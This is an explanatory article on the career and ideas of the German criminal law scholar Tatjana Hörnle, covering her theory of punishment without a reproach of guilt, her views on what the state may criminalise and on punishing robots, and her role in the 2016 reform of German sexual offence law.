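# Tatjana Hörnle: career and work of a German criminal law scholar

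## Who is Tatjana Hörnle, and how did her career run?

Tatjana Hörnle (born 1963) is a German scholar of criminal law and legal philosophy. Since June 2019 she has been a director of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg, where she heads the Department of Criminal Law. Her main subjects are the justification of punishment, the limits on what a state may criminalize, and the law of sexual offences. She has also written on emergencies in which one person can survive only if another dies.

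She still held the post in late November 2026, when the institute's page *Independent Research Groups* listed her as one of three directors, with the public law scholar Ralf Poscher and the criminologist Jean-Louis van Gelder. Her title was Managing Director in the institute's staff list *People* of May 2024 and in the November 2025 version of her profile, but Director by September 2026. Directors at the Max Planck Institute for Medical Research take turns in the managing role for agreed periods (*Board of Directors*), and a similar rotation in Freiburg would explain the change.

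### From Tübingen to Freiburg

Hörnle studied law at the University of Tübingen from 1982 to 1988 and did her practical training in Berlin from 1988 to 1991. These dates, like most of those below, come from her CV on the institute's page *Prof. Dr. Tatjana Hörnle, M.A. (Rutgers)*. German lawyers take two state examinations, one at the end of their university course and one after a paid traineeship in courts, prosecution offices, public administration and law firms. Those who pass both can become judges, prosecutors or attorneys. Hörnle passed the second examination too, according to the Max Planck Society, the research organisation to which the Freiburg institute belongs.

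From 1991 to 1993, Hörnle took a master's degree in criminal justice at Rutgers, the state university of New Jersey. American universities treat criminal justice as a separate discipline from law, and it draws as much on sociology and policy research as on legal doctrine. She therefore encountered the English-language discussion of crime and punishment before she had a German doctorate, which may help explain why she later aimed to bring the German and English-language traditions closer together.

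In 1993 she became a research assistant to Bernd Schünemann, a professor of criminal law at the University of Munich, at the university's Institute for Legal Philosophy and Legal Informatics. An assistant in a German law faculty works for one professor while writing a thesis. Hörnle received her doctorate in 1998. Her thesis already dealt with the point of punishment, according to a 2015 profile by the Berlin-Brandenburgische Akademie der Wissenschaften, *Prof. Dr. jur. Tatjana Hörnle, M.A. (Rutgers State University of New Jersey)*.

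German lawyers who want a university chair have traditionally needed a Habilitation, a qualification beyond the doctorate that usually requires a second major thesis and evidence that the candidate can teach and research a whole subject. The German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of university research, paid for Hörnle's work towards hers from 1999 to 2003, according to Academia Europaea's *Tatjana Hörnle*. She completed it in Munich in 2003 with a study of grossly offensive behaviour, a subject that led her to ask what the state may punish at all.

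In the same year she held acting professorships in Regensburg and Bochum. An acting professor fills a vacant chair and does its teaching for a limited time, a common first step for scholars who have just finished the Habilitation. The Bochum post led to a permanent appointment, and from 2004 to 2009 Hörnle held the chair for criminal law, criminal procedure and legal philosophy at the Ruhr University. The Max Planck Society dates that chair from 2003, probably because it includes the acting post, which her own CV lists separately.

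In July 2009 she moved to Humboldt University in Berlin, where her chair covered the same subjects plus comparative law. German professors advance mainly through offers from other universities, so academics treat such offers as a measure of standing. Hörnle received offers from Munich and Freiburg in 2012 but stayed in Berlin. While at Humboldt, she was also an adjunct professor at the University of Toronto (2011/2012) and a senior fellow at the Alfried Krupp Institute for Advanced Study in Greifswald (summer 2015). In the summer of 2016 she was a member of a research group in Jerusalem on the legitimacy of modern criminal law.

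Hörnle became a director in Freiburg in June 2019 but remained a professor in Berlin until the end of September. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Tatjana Hörnle* dates her departure to 1 October 2019, and some biographical notes accordingly say she started in Freiburg in October. Since November 2019 she has been an honorary professor at Humboldt, a title German universities give to people who contribute to a faculty while holding their main post elsewhere.

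### What a Max Planck director does

The Max Planck Society runs institutes for basic research, mostly in Germany, and is funded mainly by the federal government and the federal states. Its directors have more freedom than university professors. They choose their departments' research programmes and have stable, long-term funding, according to the Society's *Director at Max Planck*. When a director retires, the Society closes the department and usually reopens it under a new director with a different programme. The Society's Senate appoints directors after a selection process involving experts from inside and outside the organisation, according to the institute's *Scientific Members and Emeriti*. A department's research therefore reflects its director's choices more than is usual in a law faculty, where professors have to cover a curriculum.

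*A Brief History of the Institute* traces the Freiburg institute to 1938, when Adolf Schönke, who held the chair of criminal law at the University of Freiburg, founded a department for foreign and international criminal law. It joined the Max Planck Society in 1966 as the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law and gained a criminology group four years later. It added public law in May 2019, a month before Hörnle arrived, and took its current name in March 2020 to reflect the new directors' expertise. Its library has about 500,000 volumes, which makes it very useful for comparing legal systems.

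The three departments study different aspects of crime. Poscher's department of public law examines how the state may avert dangers before they cause harm, and what fundamental rights and the rule of law permit it to do, according to the institute's *Research Profile*. Van Gelder's criminologists study why people break or follow rules, drawing mainly on psychology. For some experiments, researchers have built houses in virtual reality and watched how convicted burglars burgle them, according to the Max Planck Society's *Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law*. Hörnle's department works on the foundations of criminal law.

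German legal scholarship is largely doctrinal, meaning that scholars interpret existing law, organise it and help courts apply it. In its research programme, *Department of Criminal Law*, Hörnle's department claims a more detached position, from which its members analyse norms and judge whether they are good. They draw on psychology and sociology for facts about how people behave, and on moral and political philosophy for standards of judgement. Their topics range from the justification of punishment and the choice of what to criminalise to sentencing and the fairness of trials.

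The programme's central idea is a "transnational" theory of criminal law, by which Hörnle's department means a discussion among scholars from different countries about problems that arise in similar form in many legal systems. This differs from international criminal law, which covers such things as war crimes and the courts that try them. Scholars start from a shared problem and compare solutions, where an older style might have described one country's code after another. One such problem is how to define sexual assault. Traditional laws required violence or threats, and any legislature that drops this requirement has to decide what should replace it. Hörnle took up the question in a project with eleven co-leaders, and in 2023 she edited a comparative volume on it for Oxford University Press.

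She also aims to strengthen the links between German criminal law scholarship and the English-language debate. In 2025 she published a chapter on the principles of criminalisation with Antony Duff, a British philosopher of criminal law. Her work has also appeared in translation, including a Japanese collection of her writings on punishment (2025).

But the department also drafts proposals for changing the law, and Hörnle writes for practitioners. Her publications include ten contributions to commentaries, which German judges and attorneys consult daily as section-by-section guides to a code. In 2023 she covered most of the provisions on sexual offences for the *Leipziger Kommentar*, which the institute calls the most comprehensive commentary on the German Criminal Code. In 2014 and 2015, before she came to Freiburg, she wrote expert reports on reforming the law on those offences. According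 to her department's project list, her projects in November 2026 included a concise account of the same field. Law schools neglect the subject, largely because the state examinations leave it out.

Two other projects on the list concern the effect of social change on criminal law. She and Ivó Coca-Vila lead one on climate activists who break minor laws to gain attention for their protests. In the other, she asks how criminal law should respond to societies that have become more plural and divided, partly through migration. Her colleagues' topics include the confiscation of criminal profits, killings of women, and who is to blame when an AI system causes what would otherwise be a crime.

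### Academies and offices

The Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities admitted Hörnle in 2015 as one of eight new members, introduced in its booklet *Neue Akademiemitglieder*. She is a full member of its social sciences class. Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide learned society, elected her in 2020. She also belongs to the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, and is a corresponding member of the academy in Mainz. In September 2024 the law faculty of the Hebrew University made her a Distinguished Fellow. The institute's announcement, *Tatjana Hörnle Named Distinguished Fellow of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem* (2024), mentions several joint events since her stay in 2016, most recently a conference on criminal law theory in Freiburg that June.

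Hörnle joined the Max Planck Society's Ethics Council in 2023 and succeeded Rüdiger Wolfrum as chair in July 2024, as the institute reported in *Research Ethics in the Max Planck Society* (2024). The council advises on the risks of research and tries to prevent the misuse of results. Its members examine new techniques, such as AI and nanotechnology, and new guidelines on matters like animal welfare. The Society founded the council in 2007 as a deliberate break with the conduct of its predecessor, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which had ignored ethical limits, above all under National Socialism.

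### How German lawyers test for a crime

Hörnle's arguments presuppose the three-step test for whether someone has committed a crime, which German law students learn at the start of their course. Lawyers first ask whether the person did what the offence definition describes and, for most offences, did it intentionally. If so, they ask whether there was a justification, the best-known being self-defence, which makes the act lawful even though it fits the definition. If there was none, the act is unlawful, and they go on to guilt (*Schuld*).

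Guilt here means personal blameworthiness, and has little to do with a "guilty" verdict in an English or American court. A child under fourteen or an adult in an acute psychosis can act unlawfully but without guilt. Excuses also belong to this step. They are defences that leave the act unlawful but spare the person blame and punishment.

Suppose a woman's flat is on fire, and she kicks in a neighbour's door to escape over his balcony. She has damaged his property on purpose, but she is justified because her life matters far more than a door. The neighbour has no right to stop her, though he can claim the cost of the door under civil law. Now suppose she escapes severe burns by dragging a stranger off the only ladder, and the stranger suffers them instead. She cannot claim that her body was worth more than the stranger's, so her act remains unlawful. A court may still excuse her, because judges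 do not expect heroism in that position.

The German Criminal Code has a separate rule for each kind of necessity. Under section 34, a person facing a present danger is justified only if the interest she protects substantially outweighs the one she harms. (The Civil Code has a parallel rule for damage to property, as with the door.) Section 35 excuses a person without such weighing, but only if the danger is to life, limb or liberty and threatens her, a relative or someone else close to her. It does not normally excuse people whose job obliges them to face the danger, such as firefighters.

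Both women in the example would go unpunished, but the difference affects what others at the scene may lawfully do. The stranger on the ladder may fight back, since German law permits self-defence against any unlawful attack, excused or not. Helping with the door is not an offence, but a bystander who helps pull the stranger down may commit one even if the woman doing the pulling has an excuse, because each participant's guilt is judged separately.

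Hörnle thinks the scheme could be improved. In a 2024 chapter, she considered rebuilding it so that a conviction would express reproach only for the wrong offenders had done, and no longer for their guilt.

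## What does she think punishment is for, and what may the state punish?

Hörnle's proposal to drop the reproach of guilt belongs to a theory of punishment that she has developed since the 1990s, mainly in four books. The first work in her list of publications (*Veröffentlichungsliste*, 2025) is her doctoral thesis, *Tatproportionale Strafzumessung* (1999), on sentencing in proportion to the offence. *Grob anstößiges Verhalten* (2005), her published Habilitation, examines whether criminal law should protect morals, feelings and taboos. *Straftheorien* (2011, second edition 2017) is a short book on theories of punishment, and *Kriminalstrafe ohne Schuldvorwurf* (2013) argues for punishing people without reproaching them for guilt. The books share a view of crime as a wrong that one person does to another. She gives much less weight to disobedience towards the state, or to what an offence may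 reveal about someone's character.

### Two burglars

Suppose two men break into similar flats. Each steals jewellery worth €3,000 and leaves a family afraid to sleep at home. One man has never been in court, while the other has three convictions for burglary. A German court would probably give the second man a longer sentence. Section 46 of the Criminal Code lists an offender's past among the factors judges weigh, and judges usually reason that a repeat offender ignored earlier warnings or is likely to offend again.

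Under the approach in Hörnle's thesis, the sentence depends on how serious the offence was. A judge would consider what each man did to the residents, including the invasion of their home, and whether he did it on purpose. The burglars are equal on these points. In 2013 Hörnle took the strict position that the weight of the reproach depends only on the wrong done. On that view, the earlier convictions do not count, because they do not make the second family's loss any greater.

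Hörnle thinks that judges should base a sentence on the crime already committed, and that a judge who stresses the risk of reoffending may impose a sentence far out of proportion to the offence. German law has a separate measure, preventive detention, for people who remain dangerous after serving their sentence, but a burglar would not normally qualify. An experienced burglar would therefore leave prison as early as a novice, which courts that worry about further burglaries will find hard to accept.

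Supporters of proportionate sentencing disagree about how previous convictions should affect a sentence. Andrew von Hirsch, a leading advocate of the approach and Hörnle's co-author on a 1995 article about censure, has long defended a discount for first offenders because he thinks people deserve some tolerance for a lapse. The discount shrinks with each conviction and then disappears. Under this scheme the two burglars would still receive different sentences, though the difference would be smaller than it is in German courts now.

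### A message to the victim

A rule of proportion can settle how much to punish, but not why the state should punish at all. In *Straftheorien*, Hörnle sorts the usual answers into preventive and expressive theories. According to preventive theories, the state punishes to reduce future crime, for instance by deterring people or strengthening their trust in the law. According to expressive theories, it punishes to convey disapproval of what the offender did. Some expressive theorists think the message mainly reaffirms the rule the offender broke. Hörnle thinks it also concerns particular people, above all the victim.

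In an example from her 2013 book, a man deliberately smashes a heavy beer mug on another man's head after a quarrel in a pub, and the victim suffers from the skull injury for months. A civil court can make the attacker pay for the financial loss, but Hörnle doubts that it can deal adequately with the violation itself. The victim may need to hear that the attacker wronged him, and a conviction makes this clear. It also assures him that he neither brought the injury on himself nor merely had bad luck, as she explains in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (2024), the opening chapter of a volume edited by Sabine Gless and Helena Whalen-Bridge.

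Victims do not control the verdict on this view. Hörnle wants the state to remain responsible for prosecution, which it took over to prevent feuds and arbitrary revenge. She describes the state as a trustee that adopts the victim's viewpoint but applies uniform standards, so an offender is not punished more harshly because the victim is vengeful rather than forgiving.

In *Strafe und Kommunikation*, Peters classifies Hörnle's theory of punishment as communication to the victim, and Antony Duff's as communication to the person punished. But Hörnle's theory also includes communication with the offender. Her 2013 book describes a criminal trial as a dialogue in which the defendant must be able to understand the reproach and answer it.

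It is harder to explain why the state should add prison or a fine to its reproach. Hörnle argued in 2013 that this hard treatment makes the reproach clear. If a court condemned the attacker in the pub and then sent him home, his victim might doubt that it meant what it said. But her answer is brief, and she does not show why making the reproach clear has to involve suffering. Duff has a fuller account, in which punishment is a kind of secular penance that helps offenders face what they did. However, his account requires a more ambitious state, one that takes an interest in its citizens' repentance.

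### Why she would drop the reproach of guilt

German courts have tied punishment to guilt for decades. In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest criminal court, held that the reproach of guilt is that the offender chose wrong although he could have chosen right. The Federal Constitutional Court used similar language in 2009. In an English article for the *Bergen Journal of Criminal Law and Criminal Justice*, Hörnle traces the principle to post-war criminal law doctrine and notes that the Constitutional Court bases it on human dignity.

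Hörnle objects that courts cannot establish that "you could have decided otherwise" is true of a real person at a particular moment. The claim ought to be true, because when a court makes it, the state condemns a citizen, and that intrudes on the citizen's rights even before any prison term begins.

Hörnle relies on what she considers the most plausible scientific model of how people decide, and does not try to prove that everything in the universe is determined. On this model, every decision depends on processes in the brain, many of them unconscious. These processes influence which reasons come to mind and probably also which impulse people act on. People weigh reasons, but only with the moral understanding and self-control that their genes and experience have given them by then. They can learn and change over the years, but they cannot exceed their present capacities at the moment of decision.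 Her argument does not rest on the much-criticised experiments of the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet, who measured brain activity that preceded people's conscious decisions to move.

Hörnle thinks the useful question is whether people are free enough for a particular consequence, and she does not conclude that nobody is free. The law can treat adults as free to sign contracts or run their own lives, because they benefit from being treated that way. Telling a certain Frau Müller that she could have decided differently at 8.13 p.m. on 1 February 2013 requires much better grounds.

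Other scholars have tried to save the reproach of guilt. Björn Burkhardt relies on the offender's sense of having had a choice. Hörnle replies that such feelings reveal little about how a decision came about, and that courts do not trust them in other cases. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik was convinced that he was sane, but the court in Oslo still had to form its own view from difficult expert evidence. Claus Roxin compares freedom to equality, which the law also assumes although people differ. Hörnle answers that the assumption of equality usually helps the people it applies to, whereas an assumption of freedom helps to convict them. Rolf Herzberg accepts determinism and directs the reproach at the offender's character, but Hörnle thinks a person's character is not the state's concern.

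A few writers would replace punishment with therapy and other preventive measures. Hörnle rejects this too. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Strawson, she points out that resentment and blame are basic to how people deal with one another, and she doubts that treating offenders as objects of manipulation would be more humane than punishing them.

Hörnle's own solution is to keep the reproach but change its content. A court would reproach the attacker in the pub for having wronged his victim, without saying whether he could have decided otherwise. The rule he broke must be justified, and the court must have good grounds to identify him as the person who broke it in disregard of what he owed to someone else. Hörnle borrows from the American philosopher Stephen Darwall the idea of a second-person standpoint, from which people make claims on each other. "You hurt me on purpose" is a complaint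 from that standpoint, and the victim can make it without investigating the attacker's brain.

The same idea explains why intention matters. Hörnle says that an intentional blow has a different meaning for the victim than the same injury caused by a careless driver, because only the attacker deliberately challenges the victim's rights. Many lawyers would say instead that a person who acts intentionally has more control.

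Most German criminal law scholars would object that a reproach without guilt is unfair. Arthur Kaufmann admitted that even guilt for a single act must contain some guilt for one's personality, and Reinhard Merkel holds that people ordinarily understand guilt as ultimate responsibility. If an attacker could not have decided otherwise, reproaching him for wrongdoing seems no fairer than reproaching him for guilt. Hörnle replies from the victim's point of view. Even if the attacker proves that a miserable family life damaged his personality when he was young, he has still wronged the man he hit, and in her view that judgement is enough for a criminal reproach. She adds that judges who do not claim to know an offender's ultimate responsibility may be less self-righteous and more restrained in sentencing.

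The reply shows that the victim has a legitimate complaint. It is less convincing as a justification to the attacker, who will go to prison because of it. Hörnle herself argues against assuming free choice for the good of society, insisting that the state must be able to justify its reproaches to the people it convicts. Her case depends on whether "you wronged him" is fair to someone who may have been unable to act differently. She thinks it is, because the statement is true and is not about the attacker's inner life. This will not satisfy readers who believe that blame always implies the person could have acted differently.

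### What would change in the law

Most of the changes would be small. Where several provisions of the Criminal Code describe a person as acting "without guilt", Hörnle would state only that the person goes unpunished. Children under fourteen and people with severe mental disorders would remain exempt, but the reason would now be that they cannot take part in a dialogue about norms, so reproaching them would be pointless. She would have lawyers consider whether a person has this capacity at the start of the test for a crime, before they ask what the person did. Excuses such as the one in section 35 would survive because the community can understand how someone in an extreme situation came to do wrong, though she concedes that the victim may see it differently.

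Hörnle's proposal to abolish section 21 would make a practical difference, because the section lets courts reduce the sentence if a mental disorder or severe intoxication substantially impaired the offender's ability to recognise the wrong or to act on that insight. She had accepted such reductions in her thesis but had changed her mind by 2013. If one of the two burglars had been very drunk, the family would have lost just as much. She also finds it arbitrary to make allowances for people with a diagnosis when everyone differs in self-control. She warns that as scientists find more abnormalities in the brains of violent offenders, courts might regularly have to reduce the sentences of the most brutal.

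Hörnle expected massive opposition to this, and the Criminal Code still contains the section. But scholars still discuss her wider proposal. In a review of a volume on the guilt principle in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, Schiemann (2025) notes that its editors, Wolfgang Wohlers and Kurt Seelmann, take up her suggestion to give up the term. Hörnle returned to the underlying idea in a 2025 article on what the second-person viewpoint means for criminal law doctrine (listed by the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law).

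### What the state may punish

Hörnle starts from the rights of others when she asks what the state may punish because, in her view, a conviction makes clear that the offender wronged someone who was entitled to different treatment. Some offences, such as tax evasion, have no individual victim, and in those cases the offender wrongs all citizens together. She does not accept that conduct is punishable merely because most people find it disgusting or sinful.

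Kubiciel (2014) compares her position in *Welches Verhalten darf der Staat kriminalisieren* with that of Paul Johann Anselm von Feuerbach, who helped found modern German criminal law scholarship in the early nineteenth century. Feuerbach, too, denied that the state may punish all grossly offensive conduct that moral or religious norms condemn, and looked for a violation of rights.

Incest between adult siblings is a good test of her view of what the state may punish. In 2008 the Constitutional Court upheld the German ban on it, and Hörnle published a constitutional critique of the decision the same year. If both siblings consent, it is hard to name anyone whose rights they violate. On her approach, the strength of a taboo is no reason to send people to prison. The case would be different if one sibling had coerced the other.

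Offensive speech is a harder case because it can hurt listeners. Hörnle has written the sections on religious offences for the *Münchener Kommentar*, a major commentary on the Criminal Code, since 2005. On her approach, threats against believers would justify punishment because believers have a right to live in safety, but their distress at a crude joke about their faith would not by itself be enough. The headline of her 2025 interview with the news site Legal Tribune Online, on taboos and free speech, quotes her as saying that criminal law is "no moral super-authority".

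Legislators sometimes appeal to human dignity when they cannot identify a victim, since almost any shocking act can seem undignified. Hörnle's account makes this harder because it describes dignity as freedom from humiliation. This definition, from a 2008 article, shifts the focus from a general idea of decent behaviour to a person who has been humiliated.

Her position is close to Duff's in some respects, but he starts from the idea that crimes are public wrongs, which concern the political community as a whole. For Hörnle, an assault remains a wrong against the injured person, and the community takes over the reproach because it has an interest in keeping the peace. She was one of five critics of his 2018 book *The Realm of Criminal Law*. His reply, *Criminal Law, Civil Order and Public Wrongs* (Duff 2019), discusses how criminal law can work in societies with deep cultural divisions, and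 how much room there is for "thick" principles of criminalisation, tests with enough content to guide legislators. Six years later the two published their joint chapter, *Principles of criminalisation*.

Hörnle places the burden of proof on legislators, as her chapter on robots illustrates. Campaigners have called for a ban on sex robots. She would first ask them why the robots are worse than sex dolls, and whether the robots are likely to have bad effects on a sizeable number of people. The campaigners would also have to explain what is morally wrong with using the robots. Even if they did so convincingly, they would still have to explain why the state should enforce sexual morality.

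### Robots in the dock

The chapter also considers what should happen after a robot injures someone. Prosecutors would normally look first at the people who built and programmed it. They might struggle to prove negligence, because many people contribute to a robot and because one that learns may behave in ways its programmers could not foresee. The law could instead treat exposing the public to such an unpredictable device as negligent in itself. Hörnle thinks this might be reasonable when self-learning robots first reach the market, but she doubts that it is a good long-term rule. She thinks people should not be punished just for developing and selling robots that learn, and would prefer strict licensing and civil compensation that does not require proof of negligence.

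Her practical reason for restraint is that overly strict standards of care may hold back machines that could take over tedious work or reduce road accidents. Injured people would still need money, and insurance could provide it more reliably than a prosecution. But compensation does not include the reproach she considers important for victims of crime, so she asks whether a court could reproach the robot itself.

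Many criminal law theorists rule out punishing robots on the grounds that they lack guilt or free will. Hörnle calls the appeal to tradition "at best a weak argument", since criminal law has changed before. Her own theory also makes the idea easier to consider, because a conviction does not depend on whether the defendant could have chosen otherwise. The main requirement is the ability to take part in communication about norms. An advanced robot might understand what people consider wrong and why, explain what it did, and adjust its behaviour. She thinks it could differ in these respects from an animal or a young child.

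Deterrence would probably not work on robots in the usual way. The threat of punishment is meant for people who know a rule but are tempted to break it, and Hörnle expects robots to be free of the greed and emotion that tempt people. This is the most doubtful step in her argument, because a machine without emotions could still break a rule that stood in the way of its goal. She thinks punishment is more likely to influence manufacturers, who might take more care in order to avoid public condemnation of their products.

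Censuring a robot might still be of some use to victims. A person injured by a robot may want an official statement that the injury was a wrong and not just bad luck. Some theorists object that a robot could not understand suffering, but Hörnle does not think censure requires a shared feeling of pain.

Hard treatment is more of a problem, because it is difficult to imagine what would count as a burden for a robot, let alone how to enforce it. Hörnle suggests that a fully rational machine might not need hard treatment, since it could take the court's message into account in future. But in her 2013 book, hard treatment is the part of punishment that makes the reproach clear. The public might regard a trial without hard treatment as pointless or even a travesty, and she says that only empirical research could settle whether they would.

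She also wonders whether life with robots will change how people judge each other. German courts are fairly lenient towards human weakness, including drunkenness, and they might become less so once people are used to the more rational decisions of machines. She presents this only as a hypothesis. Such a change would bring the courts closer to the view of section 21 that she had reached in 2013.

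## What part did she play in changing the law on sexual offences?

Until 2016, German courts had to acquit some defendants who had plainly ignored another person's refusal. Hörnle argued for changing the law as an expert for a human rights institute and for parliament, though others had called for a change before she did. Her view that a crime must wrong someone mostly leads her to ask for less criminal law, but on sexual offences it led her to ask for more.

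### When a refusal was not enough

The old section 177 went back to the Criminal Code of 1871. To convict someone under it, a court had to find coercion, meaning force, a threat to life or limb, or (from 1997) the exploitation of a situation in which the victim was defenceless. Judges interpreted these terms narrowly, accepting defencelessness only if victims gave up resisting because they feared serious injury or death, and force only if the attacker used it to obtain sex. A man who beat his partner in a rage and then decided to exploit her fear could therefore escape conviction.

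In her written testimony to the Bundestag, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, Hörnle (2016) describes a case in which a case manager at a job centre asked a 27-year-old client for a kiss. She let him kiss her, hoping she could then leave. He asked for oral sex. She said no, but he put his penis in her mouth anyway, and she did not fight back. Then he stood beside her and masturbated. The regional court in Siegen acquitted him. In 2015 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the acquittal, but only because the lower court had failed to treat the masturbation as exhibitionism. Both courts agreed that ignoring her refusal was not in itself a crime.

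Quick grabs at someone's breasts or buttocks through clothing were not normally sexual offences either, because judges considered them too minor. Many Germans learned this only after New Year's Eve 2015, when groups of men assaulted women in Cologne. In a 2016 article for the feminist law journal *Streit*, Hörnle pointed out that most commentators had assumed groping was punishable.

### The 2015 report

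The Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's 2011 treaty on violence against women, gave reformers a legal argument because Article 36 requires member states to punish all non-consensual sexual acts. Germany had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it when the German Institute for Human Rights commissioned Hörnle to work out how section 177 should change. She compared several wordings that made the lack of consent decisive and recommended one, according to the abstract of the institute's *Menschenrechtliche Verpflichtungen aus der Istanbul-Konvention* (2015).

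Her text would have punished anyone who performs sexual acts on a person "against the declared will" of that person, or in circumstances where "lack of consent is obvious". The civil liberties group Humanistische Union quotes it in *Bestehende Strafbarkeitslücken bei sexueller Gewalt und Vergewaltigung*. The job centre client met the first condition because she had declared her will by saying no. The second was meant for people who have no chance to refuse, such as a woman whom strangers suddenly grab in a crowd.

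Hörnle argued in her testimony that the law does not expect victims of other crimes to protect themselves. A thief is guilty even if the owner left a window open, and a swindler is guilty even if his victim was naive. This was her reply to defenders of the old law, who could object that a more forceful woman would have shouted at the case manager, pushed him away or left the room. Resistance can also make an attacker more violent.

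Hörnle made a related objection to the government's reform bill, which kept the old model and added exceptions. One exception covered victims who feared serious harm if they resisted. But someone in the position of the client, who had come to talk about finding work, might honestly say only that she was stunned and did not know what to do. Hörnle thought the client's "no" should be enough, whatever had kept her from resisting.

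### What parliament adopted

On 1 June 2016 Hörnle was one of seven experts at a hearing of the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 101. Sitzung* (2016). Politicians were already working towards reform, and that day the committee's members received a paper outlining an offence based simply on acting against a person's will. The Bundestag passed the reform in July, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, approved it on 23 September, as the Library of Congress reported in *Germany* (2016).

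The new section 177(1) punishes sexual acts "against the recognisable will" of another person with six months to five years in prison, as Hoven (2018) quotes it in *Reform des Sexualstrafrechts*. A court could now convict the case manager of rape. Hörnle had proposed "declared" instead of "recognisable", the term in a Left party bill. Jörg Eisele, a criminal law professor, defended "recognisable" at the hearing with the example of a violent man who asks his victim whether she agrees. Eisele argued that her declaration is worthless because she will say yes. Hörnle expected little practical difference between the terms, because she thought people could declare their will by gestures as well as words.

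Parliament did not use her phrase about obvious lack of consent. Eisele had objected that consent is always lacking when someone says nothing, so the phrase would in effect require active agreement. In her testimony, Hörnle still considered the phrase constitutional, but she now leaned towards describing the circumstances in more detail so that people could see from the text what is forbidden. Section 177(2) lists such circumstances, including when an offender exploits a moment of surprise or a person's inability to form or express a refusal.

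The new rule on force also matches her advice. She had warned that phrases like "by force" would let judges go on asking why the attacker had used it. Section 177(5) sets a higher minimum sentence if the attacker uses force against the victim, and it does not mention his purpose.

Parliament departed from her advice on groping and on attacks by groups. On groping, she preferred to delete the rule that excluded minor sexual acts, which she considered simpler than creating a new offence. Parliament kept the rule and made sexual harassment by touching an offence under section 184i. For group attacks, she had sketched an offence limited to people who physically attack the victim, since she did not think merely standing by was a wrong. The new section 184j is broader and covers people who further an offence by joining a group that crowds a victim, if another member then commits sexual assault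 or harassment.

It is hard to say how much of the reform was due to her. The German Women Lawyers' Association (Deutscher Juristinnenbund) had already called for an offence based on lack of consent in May 2014, in its *Stellungnahme zur grundsätzlichen Notwendigkeit einer Anpassung des Sexualstrafrechts* (2014). In January 2015 the criminal law professor Renzikowski (2015) reached the same reading of Article 36 in *Lücken beim Schutz der sexuellen Selbstbestimmung aus menschenrechtlicher Sicht*. The human rights institute listed her report as one of seven reform proposals in its own written evidence to the Bundestag in 2016. The public reaction to Cologne also helped the reform, as the women lawyers' representative told the committee.

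Her influence is clearest in the Bundesrat's opinion on the government's bill, which used her term "declared will" and took up her idea of obvious lack of consent. She also sat on the justice ministry's commission on sexual offences, as she mentions in *The New German Law on Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment* (2017), but the commission delivered its final report in July 2017, a year after the Bundestag voted.

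### "No means no" and "only yes means yes"

Under a "no means no" rule, a person commits an offence only if he overrides a refusal he could recognise. Under "only yes means yes", he commits an offence unless the other person has agreed in words or by behaviour. The rules give the same result when someone says no or joins in willingly, but differ when someone lies still and says nothing.

Hörnle prefers the German rule to one based on agreement. In a 2015 article, she criticised affirmative consent ("only yes means yes") as a standard for criminal law. In her testimony, she opposed a general clause for cases in which the victim stayed silent or said yes. She wanted the law to describe the exceptional situations in which nobody can reasonably expect a refusal. Her examples include a knife at the throat, sex during psychotherapy, and a home where the victim has learned from earlier beatings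 that saying no is useless. Hörnle (2018), *#MeToo*, an article on the campaign against sexual harassment, discusses advantages and disadvantages of both rules and argues that modern law must focus on consent and communication.

Some critics thought even "no means no" went too far. Thomas Fischer, then a presiding judge at the Federal Court of Justice, and the criminologist Monika Frommel defended the old law. Hörnle answered in 2017 that consent-based laws were not "pipe dreams of crazy feminists", because England had had one since 2003. The Bundesrat worried that separated couples would use criminal complaints as weapons, and it asked for an exception for surprise acts within intimate relationships. Hörnle replied that former partners also report each other for embezzlement when they quarrel over the furniture, and that prosecutors can drop trivial cases.

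Pressure to change the law now comes mainly from those who think it does not go far enough. In a statement on a human trafficking bill, the women lawyers' association argued that section 177 still does not meet Article 36 (Deutscher Juristinnenbund, 2025). In 2026 the Bundesrat asked the government for an "only yes means yes" law, because victims cannot always make a refusal recognisable. A bill in the Bundestag would write that rule into section 177(1).

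The list in section 177(2) weakens the Bundesrat's argument, since it already protects people who cannot express a refusal. But the prosecution must prove that the offender knew of this inability and exploited it. If the job centre client had frozen before she could say no, the case manager might have claimed that he took her silence for agreement. Under Hörnle's approach, some of these cases end without a conviction. A rule based on agreement would make it riskier to rely on silence, though a court would still have to decide what both people's behaviour had meant.

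The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law lists Claes Lernestedt from Sweden, Nora Scheidegger from Switzerland, and the Americans Stephen Schulhofer and Erin Murphy among the co-leaders of Hörnle's comparative project on sexual offences. Her 2023 volume on the subject is *Sexual Assault: Law Reform in a Comparative Perspective*. Since 2018, Swedish courts have asked whether the other person took part voluntarily, and they can also convict someone who was grossly careless about this. Switzerland chose a middle course in 2024, keeping the requirement of a refusal but also punishing anyone who exploits a victim's state of shock.

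### Offences against children

Hörnle wrote her first expert report on sexual offences in 2014, with two co-authors, for the government's independent commissioner on child sexual abuse. It dealt with the law protecting minors. In 2020 the government proposed renaming "sexual abuse of children" as "sexualised violence against children", partly to brand every such act as violence. In a statement to the Bundestag that December, Hörnle objected that a wish to brand conduct was not a rational reason for changing criminal law. Parliament kept the old name for the offence.

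She and her colleague Carina Tetal are also studying offences involving images of child sexual abuse. Legislators often justify severe sentences for possessing such images by arguing that the sentences prevent later abuse. This assumes that many people who look at the images would otherwise abuse children themselves, a factual claim that researchers can examine. Even if few would, Hörnle's theory would still support punishment, because the images wrong the children shown in them.

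### Mistaken identity and verbal harassment

Two articles from 2026 concern the limits of the new law. In one, Hörnle discusses sex obtained by exploiting a mistake about identity. For example, a man might slip into a dark bedroom where a half-asleep woman takes him for her boyfriend. She has not refused, and she may even respond to him. Hörnle examines two ways a court could apply section 177. It could find that he acted against her recognisable will, or that he exploited a moment of surprise.

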